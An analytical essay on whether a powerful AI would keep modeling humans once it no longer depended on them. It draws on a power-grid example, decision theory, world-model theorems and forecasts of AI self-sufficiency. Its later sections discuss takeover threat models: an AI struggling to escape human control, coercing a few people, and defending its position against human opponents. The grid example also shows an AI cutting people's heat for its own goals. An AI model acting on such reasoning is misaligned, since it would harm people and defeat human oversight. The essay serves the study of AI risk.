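# Would a Powerful AI Keep Modeling Humans Once It No Longer Needed Them?

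## What is the argument, and what would it mean for a model of humans to degrade?

An AI system that works with people can usually predict, to some degree, what they believe, what they want and what they are likely to do next. It has this ability partly because misjudging the people it relies on leads to worse results. If an AI became powerful enough to manage without people, it might stop predicting them, and people might lose any protection that its understanding of them had provided. Whether this would happen depends on several claims that are easy to confuse, and a single case helps to distinguish them.

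Suppose an AI runs a regional power grid. It decides which generators run, monitors the lines and sends out human crews when something breaks. When a storm brings down a line, the AI needs to know whether the crew chief believes the line is dead or got the wrong impression from an earlier message. It also needs to predict whether people sixteen hours into a shift will agree to another job, and whether they will skip a safety check if they do. A wrong guess could leave a town without power for longer or kill a lineworker. Some years later, the grid company replaces the crews with robots that report their own position, battery level and faults and go where the AI sends them, so the AI no longer needs to know what a crew chief believes to get the line repaired.

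Human crews still do the work. The American energy sector employed roughly 8.5 million people in 2024, according to federal figures in Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026). The article mentions humanoid robots as a possible way to reduce the workload if there aren't enough workers.

The argument about what the change of crews would do to the AI runs in six steps:

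1. Modeling people takes effort: computing time, memory and a supply of fresh data about them.
2. Effort goes where it pays.
3. Modeling people pays because the AI depends on them.
4. Enough power ends that dependence.
5. So the modeling lapses.
6. Any restraint that relied on the modeling lapses too.

The restraint in step 6 can be ordinary. When the AI uses human crews, it does not send exhausted people up a pylon, because it predicts that they would fall or quit.

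As written, step 3 is too weak to support step 5, which follows only if dependence is the *only* thing that makes modeling people worthwhile. An AI that also cared about people, or that could predict them with little extra computation as a by-product of other work, would have no reason to stop once it had robots. Step 2 also relies on an unstated assumption that something redirects the effort, which could be the AI's own planning, further training or an engineer cutting costs. A trained network whose internal settings no longer change will keep computing whatever it computed before, whether or not the result is useful.

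### The terms

A *model of humans* is whatever in a system lets it predict or infer people's beliefs, wants, feelings and actions. It need not be a separate component or work the way human understanding does. In *Sympathetic Minds*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people predict each other by empathy, in which a person's brain puts itself into a state like the other person's and uses the result as a prediction. He says an AI could instead form hypotheses about the other mind as it would about any complicated object. The grid AI's model of its crews might consist partly of fatigue curves and partly of general knowledge about how people misread instructions.

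*Dependence* is how much other people's actions affect an agent's results, whether they help or hinder it. A saboteur gives the grid AI a reason to predict people, even though the AI wants nothing from the saboteur.

*Power* is control over outcomes, one's own or other people's. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures a disease gains power-to and may increase everyone else's too, whereas illegitimate power-over always leaves somebody else worse off.

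Something has *instrumental value* if it is useful as a means to something else the agent wants. Here, "wants" means only that the system picks actions that make some outcomes more likely than others. Money and power are standard examples, and power helps with nearly any goal. In step 3, the people have instrumental value as workers, and the model has instrumental value as a way to predict them. One can have value without the other. For example, the AI can benefit a lot from predicting the saboteur well, even though the saboteur is worth nothing to it.

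*Concern* means giving weight to people's welfare or wishes for their own sake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the case for expecting AI to seek power, illustrates it with the author's attitude to money. The author would find more money very useful, but also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and would not abandon these even for a great instrumental gain. An agent like that has a reason to keep track of people even after it no longer needs them.

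### Power without independence

Step 4 moves from power to the end of dependence, and the two are easy to confuse because they so often travel together. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), gave the cleanest way to hold them apart. Emerson's starting point is that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so that "X has power" means little until someone specifies over whom. One party's power over another is the amount of resistance it could overcome, and it equals the other's dependence. For the grid this gives two equations:

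- power of the AI over the crews = dependence of the crews on the AI
- power of the crews over the AI = dependence of the AI on the crews

The argument about modeling works only if the AI comes to depend less on the crews, and that dependence is in the second equation. Gaining power over the crews changes the first equation. Suppose the AI also takes charge of the district's water and heating. The crews and their families now rely on it more, so its power over them has grown, but it still needs them to climb pylons as much as before. It may even need them more, because it has more equipment for them to fix.

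The arrival of the robots instead gives the AI another source of repairs. In Emerson's account, a party's dependence rises with how much it wants the things the other can provide, and falls as those things become available elsewhere, allowing for the cost of the alternative. (Emerson specifies only these directions and leaves the exact function to experiment.) The robots therefore lower the AI's dependence on the crews, and with it the crews' power, since a strike would no longer leave the AI without repairs. Robots that cost ten times as much per repair would lower it less. The AI's power over the crews need not have grown at all.

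Definitions of power in psychology tend to blur the difference between controlling others and not depending on them. *The Conceptualization of Power and the Nature of Interdependency* gives a common definition, the ability to control one's own and others' resources, and adds that the powerful depend less on other people's resources than other people depend on theirs. This only compares the two sides, so a party can depend less than its partner and still depend a great deal. Experiments often change control and dependence at once. In *Social Power Increases Interoceptive Accuracy*, Moeini-Jazani, Knoeferle and colleagues (2017) tried to make some students feel powerful by telling them they would be "managers" who would judge a subordinate's work and set the subordinate's share of a cash reward. This gave the managers both control and relative independence. *Power Can Bias Impression Processes*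 separates the two more carefully. One of its studies varied control over internship applicants without varying dependency, and another varied the two separately.

An AI could be very powerful and still depend heavily on humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, describes a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs people wearing cameras and earpieces to do the physical work. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and doubts that they would put up with it. An AI in that position would have more power than any government in history, but it would still need to predict what its workers would tolerate. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, also writes in a January 2026 essay that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep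 robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

At the opposite end of the scale, that essay defines a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died, because it has the chips, power plants and robots to maintain them. Step 4 is most plausible for this kind of power, the power to do without people. Even then it may not be enough. Robots that replace a grid's human crews end the AI's dependence on one group of people for one kind of work, but the grid still has human customers, who all turn on their heaters at once when it gets cold, and a government that could order the system shut down. Bales lists removing human threats, along with using human labor, as a reason an AI might seek power over people.

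### Where the argument comes from

The idea comes from Susan Fiske's work on the psychology of power. *Controlling other people* (1993) argues that powerful people pay less attention to others partly because they can control their own outcomes without doing so.

Nobody seems to have published all six steps as an argument about AI. The version above combines parts that different people wrote for different purposes, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any one of them.

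A form of step 2 appears in the title of *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), a study of artificial agents that cook together in a simple video game. Step 3 appears in *Sympathetic Minds*, where Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and "isn't yet powerful enough to have things all its own way". This AI models the humans around it, predicts their reactions and does what will make them feel favorable toward it. Yudkowsky does not say that the modeling would stop, although "yet" could be read as implying steps 4 and 5.

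Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for something close to step 4 in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence would solve almost no problem better with humans involved. One of their examples is building a power plant, where humans would only slow things down. Bales argues that if AI systems became sufficiently advanced, they would probably gain little from human labor and have little to fear from humans. Bales concludes that such an AI would have little incentive to seek power over people, which weakens one route to human disempowerment, but that it would also have lost one incentive to avoid harming them.

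The computer scientist David Duvenaud makes a parallel argument about governments in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He says that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that AI will end that need.

Bales and Duvenaud both argue that when people stop being useful, the reason to treat them well weakens. Neither needs to claim that anybody's understanding of people gets worse, which leaves step 5 without a source. The worry about treatment could stand without that step, since a state that no longer needs its citizens may still keep excellent files on them.

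### Four things "degrade" could mean

In step 5, the modeling would "lapse", and people might equally say that the AI's model of humans degrades. Either word could describe at least four different conditions, which require different evidence.

| Condition | Predicts people when asked? | Predicts them unprompted, where it affects a decision? | Right about people as they are now? | Step it bears on |
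|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lost | No | No | No | 5, on its strongest reading |
| Capability kept, not used | Yes | No | Possibly | 2 and 5 |
| Model stale | Yes, with old answers | Possibly | No | 1 and 5 |
| Model used without concern | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |

Suppose that ten years after the last crew left, a person walks into a substation, and someone asks the AI what that person is probably trying to do. If the AI can no longer give a sensible answer, it has lost the capability. Steps 1 to 4 alone don't show that this would happen. They give the AI a reason to stop running its model of humans, but the model would remain stored unless storage were scarce enough to justify erasing it or new training happened to overwrite it.

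Those steps more directly support disuse. Yudkowsky describes how easily software could do this. An AI in a dark room could shut down its vision program, move it to disk to free up memory, and load it again when the lights came on. A grid AI could do the same with its model of lineworkers. If a person is standing near a line that the robots are about to switch back on, a model on disk protects them no more than a deleted one would. Unlike a deleted model, the stored one can be reloaded, but something has to trigger that, and an AI that has stopped watching people may be slow to notice that they have begun to matter again. Disuse is also easy to miss from outside. Testing the AI with questions about people will show that the capability is intact, because the questions prompt the AI to use it.

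A model of humans can go stale even if nothing inside the AI changes, because the people change. While human crews worked the grid, each shift corrected the AI's expectations without extra effort. For example, it predicted that they would finish by four, and they finished by six. Once robots replace the crews, those corrections stop and keeping the model current takes separate effort. Staleness therefore matters for step 1, where upkeep is part of the effort, as well as for step 5. An AI with a stale model might consult it constantly and be confidently wrong, which for some purposes is worse than having no model.

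In the last condition, the AI's model of humans is still accurate. The grid AI correctly predicts that cutting power to a district in January will leave old people dangerously cold, and it cuts the power because a factory elsewhere serves its goal better. Calling this degradation stretches the word, because the failure is in the link between knowing and caring, and that link may never have existed. The AI may have treated people decently only because it needed them. Others hope that understanding people brings restraint, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a modest version of this claim. It says that AI agents with a better theory of mind (the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others) will understand human goals and values better, and so will be more capable of acting in accordance with them. This claim is only about capability, and the paper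 also warns that AI agents may deceive and manipulate people, which a good model of humans makes easier too. Step 6 therefore needs to be tested separately from steps 1 to 5. Even if those five steps are all false and the grid AI always predicts the residents correctly, it could still cut off their heat.

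## When is another person's mind worth the effort of modeling?

Step 2 of the argument, that effort goes where it pays, needs some way to measure what modeling people pays. Decision theory has a standard one. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses: the expected payoff of choosing after learning the fact, minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. If the agent picks an action *a*, and its payoff *u* also depends on an unknown fact *s*, then

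value of information = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where E means the average over everything *s* might turn out to be. In the first term the agent sees *s* and picks the best action for it. In the second it must pick one action to cover every case. The difference can't be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, but it can easily be zero.

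### A strike on the power grid

Suppose a storm brings down a main line and the grid AI has two plans. Plan A sends the human crew to repair the line. If the crew cooperates, 100 percent of the district's customers have power by nightfall. If the crew strikes, the AI uses whatever robots it has, and *x* percent have power. Plan B reroutes electricity through older lines, which takes no crew and serves 60 percent either way. The AI must commit to a plan before it knows whether the crew will strike, and it puts the chance of a strike at 0.5. Its payoff is the percentage of customers served, though an AI that cared about the crew would have another term in its payoff.

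With no robots at all, *x* is 0. Plan A then yields 50 on average, so an AI that knows nothing about the crew's intentions picks plan B and gets 60. An AI that knew would use plan A with a willing crew and plan B with a striking one, for an average of 80. Perfect knowledge of the crew is therefore worth 20. The same sum for better and better robots goes as follows:

| *x* (payoff of plan A in a strike) | Best plan without knowing | Expected payoff without knowing | Expected payoff with perfect knowledge | Value of knowing |
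|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 | A or B | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | A | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 50 | A | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| 60 | A | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 80 | A | 90 | 90 | 0 |

When *x* is between 20 and 60, the value is 0.5 × (60 − *x*), which is the chance of a strike times what the AI would save by switching to plan B. At 60, even a strike would leave the AI no worse off than plan B, so it sends the crew regardless of what it believes about them.

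People still affect the payoff at that point. When *x* is 80, a strike leaves a fifth of the customers in the dark. But no fact about the crew would change the AI's choice, so none is worth the effort of learning. Conversely, when *x* is 0, an uninformed AI picks plan B, under which the crew affects nothing. Yet knowing the crew's intentions is worth most in this case, because it could lead the AI to choose plan A instead.

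Step 4 is therefore stronger than the argument requires. Modeling people stops being worth the effort once an AI is powerful enough that it would make the same choices whatever people were like, which could happen well before it stops depending on them.

Modeling also costs something. If predicting the crew costs the AI the equivalent of 5 points, it stops being worthwhile at *x* = 50. At a cost of 0.1, it stops at 59.8. Making thought fifty times cheaper has moved the cutoff by less than 10 points, and no further saving would move it past 60. This matters because a natural reply to the argument is that a powerful AI would have so much computing power that it could model everyone anyway. It could, but cheap thought gives it a reason to do so only while the value is above zero. (At a cost of exactly zero it would have no reason to stop, either.)

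Assuming perfect knowledge overstates the value of modeling, and a less accurate model stops being useful at a lower *x*. Suppose the AI's model of the crew is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the crew will strike. Its predictions are then worth 10 instead of 20 when *x* is 0, and 4 instead of 10 when *x* is 40. At *x* = 50 they are worth nothing, even if they take no effort to produce, because a prediction of a strike is no longer reliable enough to justify switching plans.

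The cutoff also depends on the AI's other options. Suppose the AI can offer the crew a bonus that rules out a strike and costs the equivalent of 10 points, leaving a certain payoff of 90. If the robots are useless, knowing the crew's intentions is now worth only 5, because the AI can avoid the risk by paying the bonus. But that knowledge keeps some value until *x* reaches 90, because the AI now has a better response to a likely strike than plan B. An AI that is good at influencing people may therefore have a weaker but longer-lasting reason to predict them. It also needs some model of people to know that the bonus would work.

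### How people ration the effort

People seem to make a calculation of this sort, at least in small games. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, had participants steer a character around a grid toward a treasure chest. A colored barrier could block the way, and passing it took an amulet that only one of several wizards held. At each step the participant could either move or stay put and watch another character, who usually knew which wizard to visit. The researchers' model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first:

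expected cost of watching = Σ *pᵢ* (*c* · *Tᵢ* + *Cᵢ*)

Here each *i* is a guess about what the other character wants and believes, and *pᵢ* is its probability. *Tᵢ* is the number of steps of watching needed to narrow the wizards down to one or rule the guess out, *c* is the cost of each step, and *Cᵢ* is the cost of the remaining exploration.

Over four experiments, the number of steps people spent watching closely matched the model's predictions (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). People hardly watched at all on three maps where they started near the wizards and could try them with little effort. A version of the model that reasoned about minds but ignored effort still predicted that people would watch. In the first experiment, its predictions correlated with people's behavior at only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for the full model.

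Deciding that someone isn't worth modeling already takes a rough model of them, which complicates the argument about AI. To judge whether watching the other character was worth the effort, a participant first had to think about what that character might want, since a character headed for a different chest might never go near the right wizard. Similarly, if the grid AI stops predicting its crew because it expects that nothing they do will change its plans, that expectation is itself a prediction about the crew, and it could be wrong.

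In conversation, the effort is usually a matter of degree. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, study a task in which a speaker tells a listener which object to pick from a grid, while some cells are hidden from the speaker. The speaker can't see what is in those cells, and the listener has to remember that. The researchers give each person a weight *w* for the partner's view. A listener with *w* = 0 ignores the difference in views, and will choose a hidden object half the time if it fits the description as well as the right one. A listener with *w* = 1 never chooses it. Each person then picks the weight that maximizes

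expected accuracy − β · *w*

where accuracy is the chance that the listener chooses the right object and β is the price of attending to the partner's view.

If β is zero, more perspective-taking is always better. At β = 0.1, the best weight in the simulations is 0.33 for speakers and 0.55 for listeners. Speakers' accuracy rises in jumps as the weight increases. At 0.235 the simulated speaker changes from "the square" to "the blue square", and at 0.325 it adds "checked". The best weight for speakers is just past the second jump so, as on the grid, the effort is worthwhile where it changes what the agent does.

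Their first experiment tested whether speakers allow for what they can't see, using 83 pairs of people who typed to each other online. When some cells were hidden from speakers and no visible object shared the target's shape, they used 1.25 more words on average. Nearly all speakers named the shape whether or not cells were hidden, so the extra words gave the color and especially the texture. Those details would help only if the listener could see a confusable object that the speaker couldn't. This is good evidence that speakers consider the listener's view, but not that they limit the effort they put into it, since the weight on the listener's view that best fitted their behavior was close to 1. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for the effort to matter.

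The second, harder experiment reused a well-known test in which, for example, the speaker sees a cassette tape while the listener also sees a roll of tape that is hidden from the speaker. In some of the 116 pairs, the speaker had to send a scripted message such as "the tape", while in the others speakers used their own words. Listeners moved the wrong object on 51 percent of critical trials with scripted messages and 20 percent with unscripted ones. Across both groups, errors fell from 43 percent on the first critical trial to 30 percent on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as listeners relying on speakers to be clear at first, then putting in more effort when speakers weren't. That is plausible, but listeners got feedback after each mistake, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

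If they are right, a partner who does more to be understood needs less modeling, which gives the grid AI another way to stop modeling people. The company could keep its human crews and have them report their location, fatigue and willingness to work through an app. The AI would depend on them as much as before but would have less to infer. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, develop this idea into a formal theory, which they have yet to test on people. They propose that an agent reasons another level deeper about someone's mind only while the expected gain in confidence is large enough to justify the effort. They add that if neither side knows anything the other doesn't, such reasoning may not be useful, and the agent won't start it.

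It is unclear how much of this carries over to machines. β is an abstract cost, and Hawkins and colleagues don't claim to know whether it comes from memory, attention or something specific to thinking about other minds. *Mind Your Theory* (2024), a paper on theory of mind in language models, points out that deeper reasoning about minds takes people time and energy, and that language models don't have the same energy constraints. It also suggests that very shallow reasoning and shared norms can be enough for cooperation, while thinking several levels deep is more useful in competition, where a shallow reasoner may miss malicious intent. So an AI may have reason to model a saboteur in much more depth than a loyal crew, even if modeling takes it little effort.

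An agent can also use less computation without giving up on modeling. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, recorded people finding their way through six mazes, with varying amounts of information about the route and the exit, and had programs predict their moves. One program considered every combination of mental states at once. Another used simple models, each with a simplifying assumption (for instance, that the person knows the layout), and switched to a more complex one only when the simpler ones stopped fitting. The switching program used less computation and predicted people better. A grid AI built this way might assume that crews do as they are told until one of them doesn't. This model would be much coarser than the one it once had, but the AI could still return to the better one as long as it watched closely enough to notice when the coarse one failed.

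### Leaving out whatever doesn't matter

The calculations so far concern when to think about people, but a learning system must also determine what to store about them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, has a precise theory of this. Many such agents learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and they usually fit the model to everything they observe. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what its planning will use.

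Planning of this kind relies on a *value function v*, which gives the total reward the agent expects from each state onward. The agent improves its estimates by looking one step ahead:

updated value of state *s* = E[*r* + γ · *v*(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The model predicts *r* and *s*′. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions if they produce the same updates for all of them. For those purposes, the agent loses nothing by using the simpler model. If the color of the crew's trucks never affects reward, a model that leaves out the color is as good as one that includes it.

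Grimm and colleagues tested this with deliberately undersized models on simple tasks, such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Agents whose models were trained to get values right did better than agents whose models were trained to predict the next state, especially when model capacity was most limited. They think the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that methods that don't account for how a model will be used may end up modeling irrelevant features of the environment.

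This partly supports step 5. Once robots do all the repairs and nothing the crew does affects reward, a value-equivalent model can drop the crew. But it can't do so as early as the strike example might suggest. Suppose *x* is 80 and the AI can observe whether the crew is angry, and so predict whether they will strike. It chooses plan A either way, so the value of information is zero. Yet plan A is worth 80 with an angry crew and 100 with a calm one, and a model that merged the two cases would get both values wrong. A value-equivalent model therefore has to keep track of the anger until *x* reaches 100. In the same way, a system that learns to predict its own success may go on representing people well after its decisions have stopped depending on them.

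The more purposes a model serves, the less it can also omit. Grimm and colleagues prove that as they add policies and value functions, the set of adequate models shrinks until only the true model of the environment is left. If the agent already knows the rewards, then with *S* states, *A* actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions, the adequate models vary in at most *S*(*SA* − *mk*) dimensions. For example, with 10 states, 2 actions and 2 policies, the model can differ from reality in up to 100 dimensions if there are 5 value functions, and in none if there are 10.

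### Agents that need a model of everything

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. If that environment includes people, the model has to cover how they react.

Their setting is an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any action and any two states, let *P* be the true probability that the action leads from the first state to the second. Then an observer can work out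 an estimate of *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, an observer asks the agent to choose between bets. Suppose the observer wants to find out how likely a tired crew is to accept another job. The observer tells the agent to offer the job 100 times and get either at most 30 acceptances or more than 30. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The observer repeats this with 31, 32 and so on until the agent switches. If it switches around 40, the crew accepts about 40 percent of the time, and the agent must in some sense have known this to choose well. For a *P* of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals 51 steps deep and 0.05 for goals 201 steps deep.

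This result is compatible with the case for lean models, although at first it seems to contradict it. If capable agents must model everything, then more capability should mean a better model of humans, and step 5 would be false for the very AI systems the argument is about. But Grimm and colleagues show that a model can omit whatever doesn't matter to the agent's purposes, and that when those purposes are wide enough, there is nothing it can omit, and Richens and colleagues assume purposes that wide.

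The theorem requires goals that depend on the crew's behavior, such as getting a reluctant crew to take a job, and a powerful AI might not have any. Keeping the lights on with robots doesn't depend on the crew. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that it is unrealistic to require competence at everything. They prove that an agent that always responds to a given state and goal in the same way will fail badly at some sufficiently long goal unless it is perfect. They then prove a local version of the theorem, in which good performance on goals that isolate one particular transition guarantees an accurate model of that transition but not of any other. In their demonstration, an agent in a maze of 625 cells reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were in parts of the maze it had modeled well. It often went around in circles when asked to fetch a pen and write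 on paper in parts it had modeled badly. By analogy, a grid AI could have an excellent model of lines and robots and a very poor one of people, and its repair record wouldn't show that.

Other limits of the theorem matter here as well:

- An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its behavior.
- Rare events can escape. If something happens once in a thousand times, the bound for goals 201 steps deep (with δ still 0.1) allows an error more than three times the true probability, so a competent agent might treat it as impossible. A walkout by a normally loyal crew could be that rare.
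- People's beliefs and wants are not directly visible, and the original proof assumes that the agent sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. But this works because the goals still refer to the underlying states. When the goals refer only to what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, even an optimal agent need not know the world behind its observations. An AI whose goals concern meter readings could be in that position with respect to the people behind the meters.
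- The probabilities stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that was accurate when the agent learned it and went stale as people changed.

Richens and colleagues also say that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, but don't show that the agent uses it to plan. So the theorem is at most evidence that an AI would keep the ability to model people, and has no bearing on whether it would use that ability. Whether it must keep the ability depends on what kind of power it has. An AI that can reliably bring about whatever it likes, including what people do and believe, can't have lost its model of them. But an AI whose power consists of not needing people could lose that model and still do everything that doesn't involve them.

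### Keeping a model in case it is needed

Even an AI with no present use for a model of humans might keep one for later. In the grid example with good robots, *x* is 80 and knowing the crew's intentions is worth nothing. But if a software fault grounds the robots in some storms, *x* drops to 0 in those storms and the knowledge is worth 20. If keeping the model up to date takes effort equivalent to 5 points per storm, it is worthwhile only if the robots fail in more than a quarter of storms. If the effort is equivalent to 0.1 points, the threshold falls to one storm in 200. Reducing the effort makes a large difference here because the chance of a failure has raised the model's value above zero.

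This option value is probably the best purely selfish reason for an AI to keep modeling people. One limit is that the AI may be able to relearn what it has dropped. If it could rebuild its model of the crew when the robots failed, and lost only 2 points by doing so, then having kept the model would save 2 points instead of 20. Upkeep of 0.1 points per storm would then be justified only if the robots failed in at least one storm out of 20. Relearning will be easy while people and records of them are plentiful, and hard if the AI needs an answer within minutes.

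The option is also a better reason to store a model than to maintain it. Storage might take almost no resources, so even a very small chance of needing the model would justify it, but a stored model can go out of date. If its accuracy has fallen to 80 percent by the time the robots fail, it is worth 10. Below 60 percent it is worth nothing, because the AI would do just as well by choosing plan B without consulting it. An AI that followed this logic might still be able to model humans in some form, but with an old model that it rarely ran.

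An AI that is unsure of its future goals has a stronger reason to keep modeling people. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not know in advance which policies and value functions it will need, and a model reduced to fit its current purposes may be inadequate for later ones. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model lets an agent work out good plans for any well-defined objective without further trial and error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. But an AI that expects varied and unfamiliar tasks in a world full of people would be taking a risk if it left people out.

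Option value disappears only if the AI is confident that no future choice of its own will turn on what people are like.

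## When would humans stop mattering to a powerful AI's plans?

People can matter to an AI's plans as workers, officials, opponents, trading partners or objects of study. The grid AI's robots ended its need for one kind of worker but left the other roles in place. Step 4 of the argument, in which power ends dependence, holds only if all these roles end, or at least shrink until nothing about people could change the AI's choices.

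| Role | What would end it | What the AI has to model |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and suppliers | Machines that do the work, and repair each other, at a lower cost | Skill, fatigue and willingness to work |
| Officials and courts | AI systems in those posts, or enough power to ignore them | What particular people will approve or enforce |
| Opponents | Defenses that work whatever people intend | Hidden plans, alliances and bluffs |
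| Trading partners | Nothing people do, or agree not to do, is worth the price | What people will accept, and whether they will keep their word |
| Sources of information | Records or simulations that answer the AI's remaining questions | Possibly everything, while the questions last |

### What AI still needs people for

In late 2026, AI depends on people for most of the physical work that keeps it running. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number of people needed shrinks.

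So far, the AI boom has increased the competition for human labor. In the year to November, American contractors who wire data centers, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs while those who work on houses lost 27,800, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*. In early 2026, pay at electrical contractors was up 6.7 percent on the year outside housing and 2.6 percent within it. Data center developers will also pay for travel, meals and lodging to bring workers in from other parts of the country. (One industry economist blames the housing slump mostly on mortgage rates and house prices.)

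Humanoid robots can't yet take over much of this work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025, and say that most demand came from research and marketing. If robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. One bottleneck is the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, because current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

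Even if factories built 10 million robots a year, replacing 30 million workers one for one would take three years, and the factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The estimate leaves out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production, and simpler machines could do many of the jobs. But an AI that became clever enough tomorrow to do without people would probably still need them for years while factories built its robots.

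Lee expects the last few percent of the work to be the hardest to automate. A robot might do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be there for the rest. Much of the know-how also exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that AI systems will have trained on this work, because automating it is profitable, or will be able to relearn it by trial and error. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks an AI population that needs no humans is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

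People will probably stop being essential to AI research sooner than to the physical production AI depends on. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a set of forecasts from spring 2026, uses Cotra's notion of "parity". A field reaches parity when it would lose more by going back to 2020-era AI than by firing all its humans. The paper's median dates for parity are early 2031 for AI research and late 2034 for everything involved in maintaining and improving AI's physical base and winning wars. Cotra's medians are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production, which doesn't include winning wars. People could still be very useful at parity, so these dates mark a stage in the decline of each role and give little indication of when it would end.

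An AI that needs fewer workers has to model each of them more closely. If it needs tens of millions, it can treat them as a labor market and predict how many will turn up at a given wage. If only four technicians can repair a certain machine, the AI needs to know whether one of them is about to retire or is angry about a canceled vacation. As machines take over more of the work, the AI might model people in general less and a shrinking group of specialists more. Individual officials can matter too, since a permit for a new power plant may depend on one regulator's opinion of it.

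A smaller workforce is also easier to control. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might manage with a few who defect to it or whom it coerces.

### Opponents outlast workers

People who run an AI's power plants can also shut them down, so humans will probably matter as potential opponents for at least as long as they matter as workers. They could easily matter as opponents for longer, because even people without skills the AI needs can cut a cable.

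An AI wouldn't have to be much smarter than people to win a conflict with them. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. But an AI only slightly smarter than people could also lose, so it would have a strong reason to predict what they will do.

An AI that competes with people for control has more reason to model them than one that serves them, because opponents hide what they intend. Its mistakes can also be harder to undo. An AI that runs a power grid gets complaints if it restores power to the wrong district first, but if it is trying to escape human control and misjudges how much an engineer has noticed, the engineer may shut it down for good.

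An AI would therefore probably model humans most closely during a struggle for control, and would stop, if at all, only after its power was secure. It is hard to test in advance whether an AI would stop, because if people can still examine it, they can usually still switch it off.

Even a victorious AI would have to keep predicting people until it had defenses that worked regardless of what people intended. If no human can get into its control rooms, for example, it doesn't need to know who wants to. People who have built one powerful AI might also build another, which is harder to prevent. But the AI could guard against that by monitoring chip factories and large users of electricity, which takes much less insight into people's minds than uncovering a conspiracy. It could also avoid people as swimmers avoid jellyfish, which would require knowing little more than where they are and that they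 can do harm.

### Ants, bees and chickens

Humans would probably stop mattering first as researchers, then as manual workers, then as opponents. Their role as trading partners has no fixed place in this order, because people who can neither run an AI's machines nor threaten them may still have something to offer.

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this is mainly because humans can't communicate with ants, rather than because ants are weak. Feeding a million ants would cost about $3 a day in sugar, and Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. They could also work inside pipes, where humans can't reach. But humans have no way to offer them the work, and ants may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes.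 AI can talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

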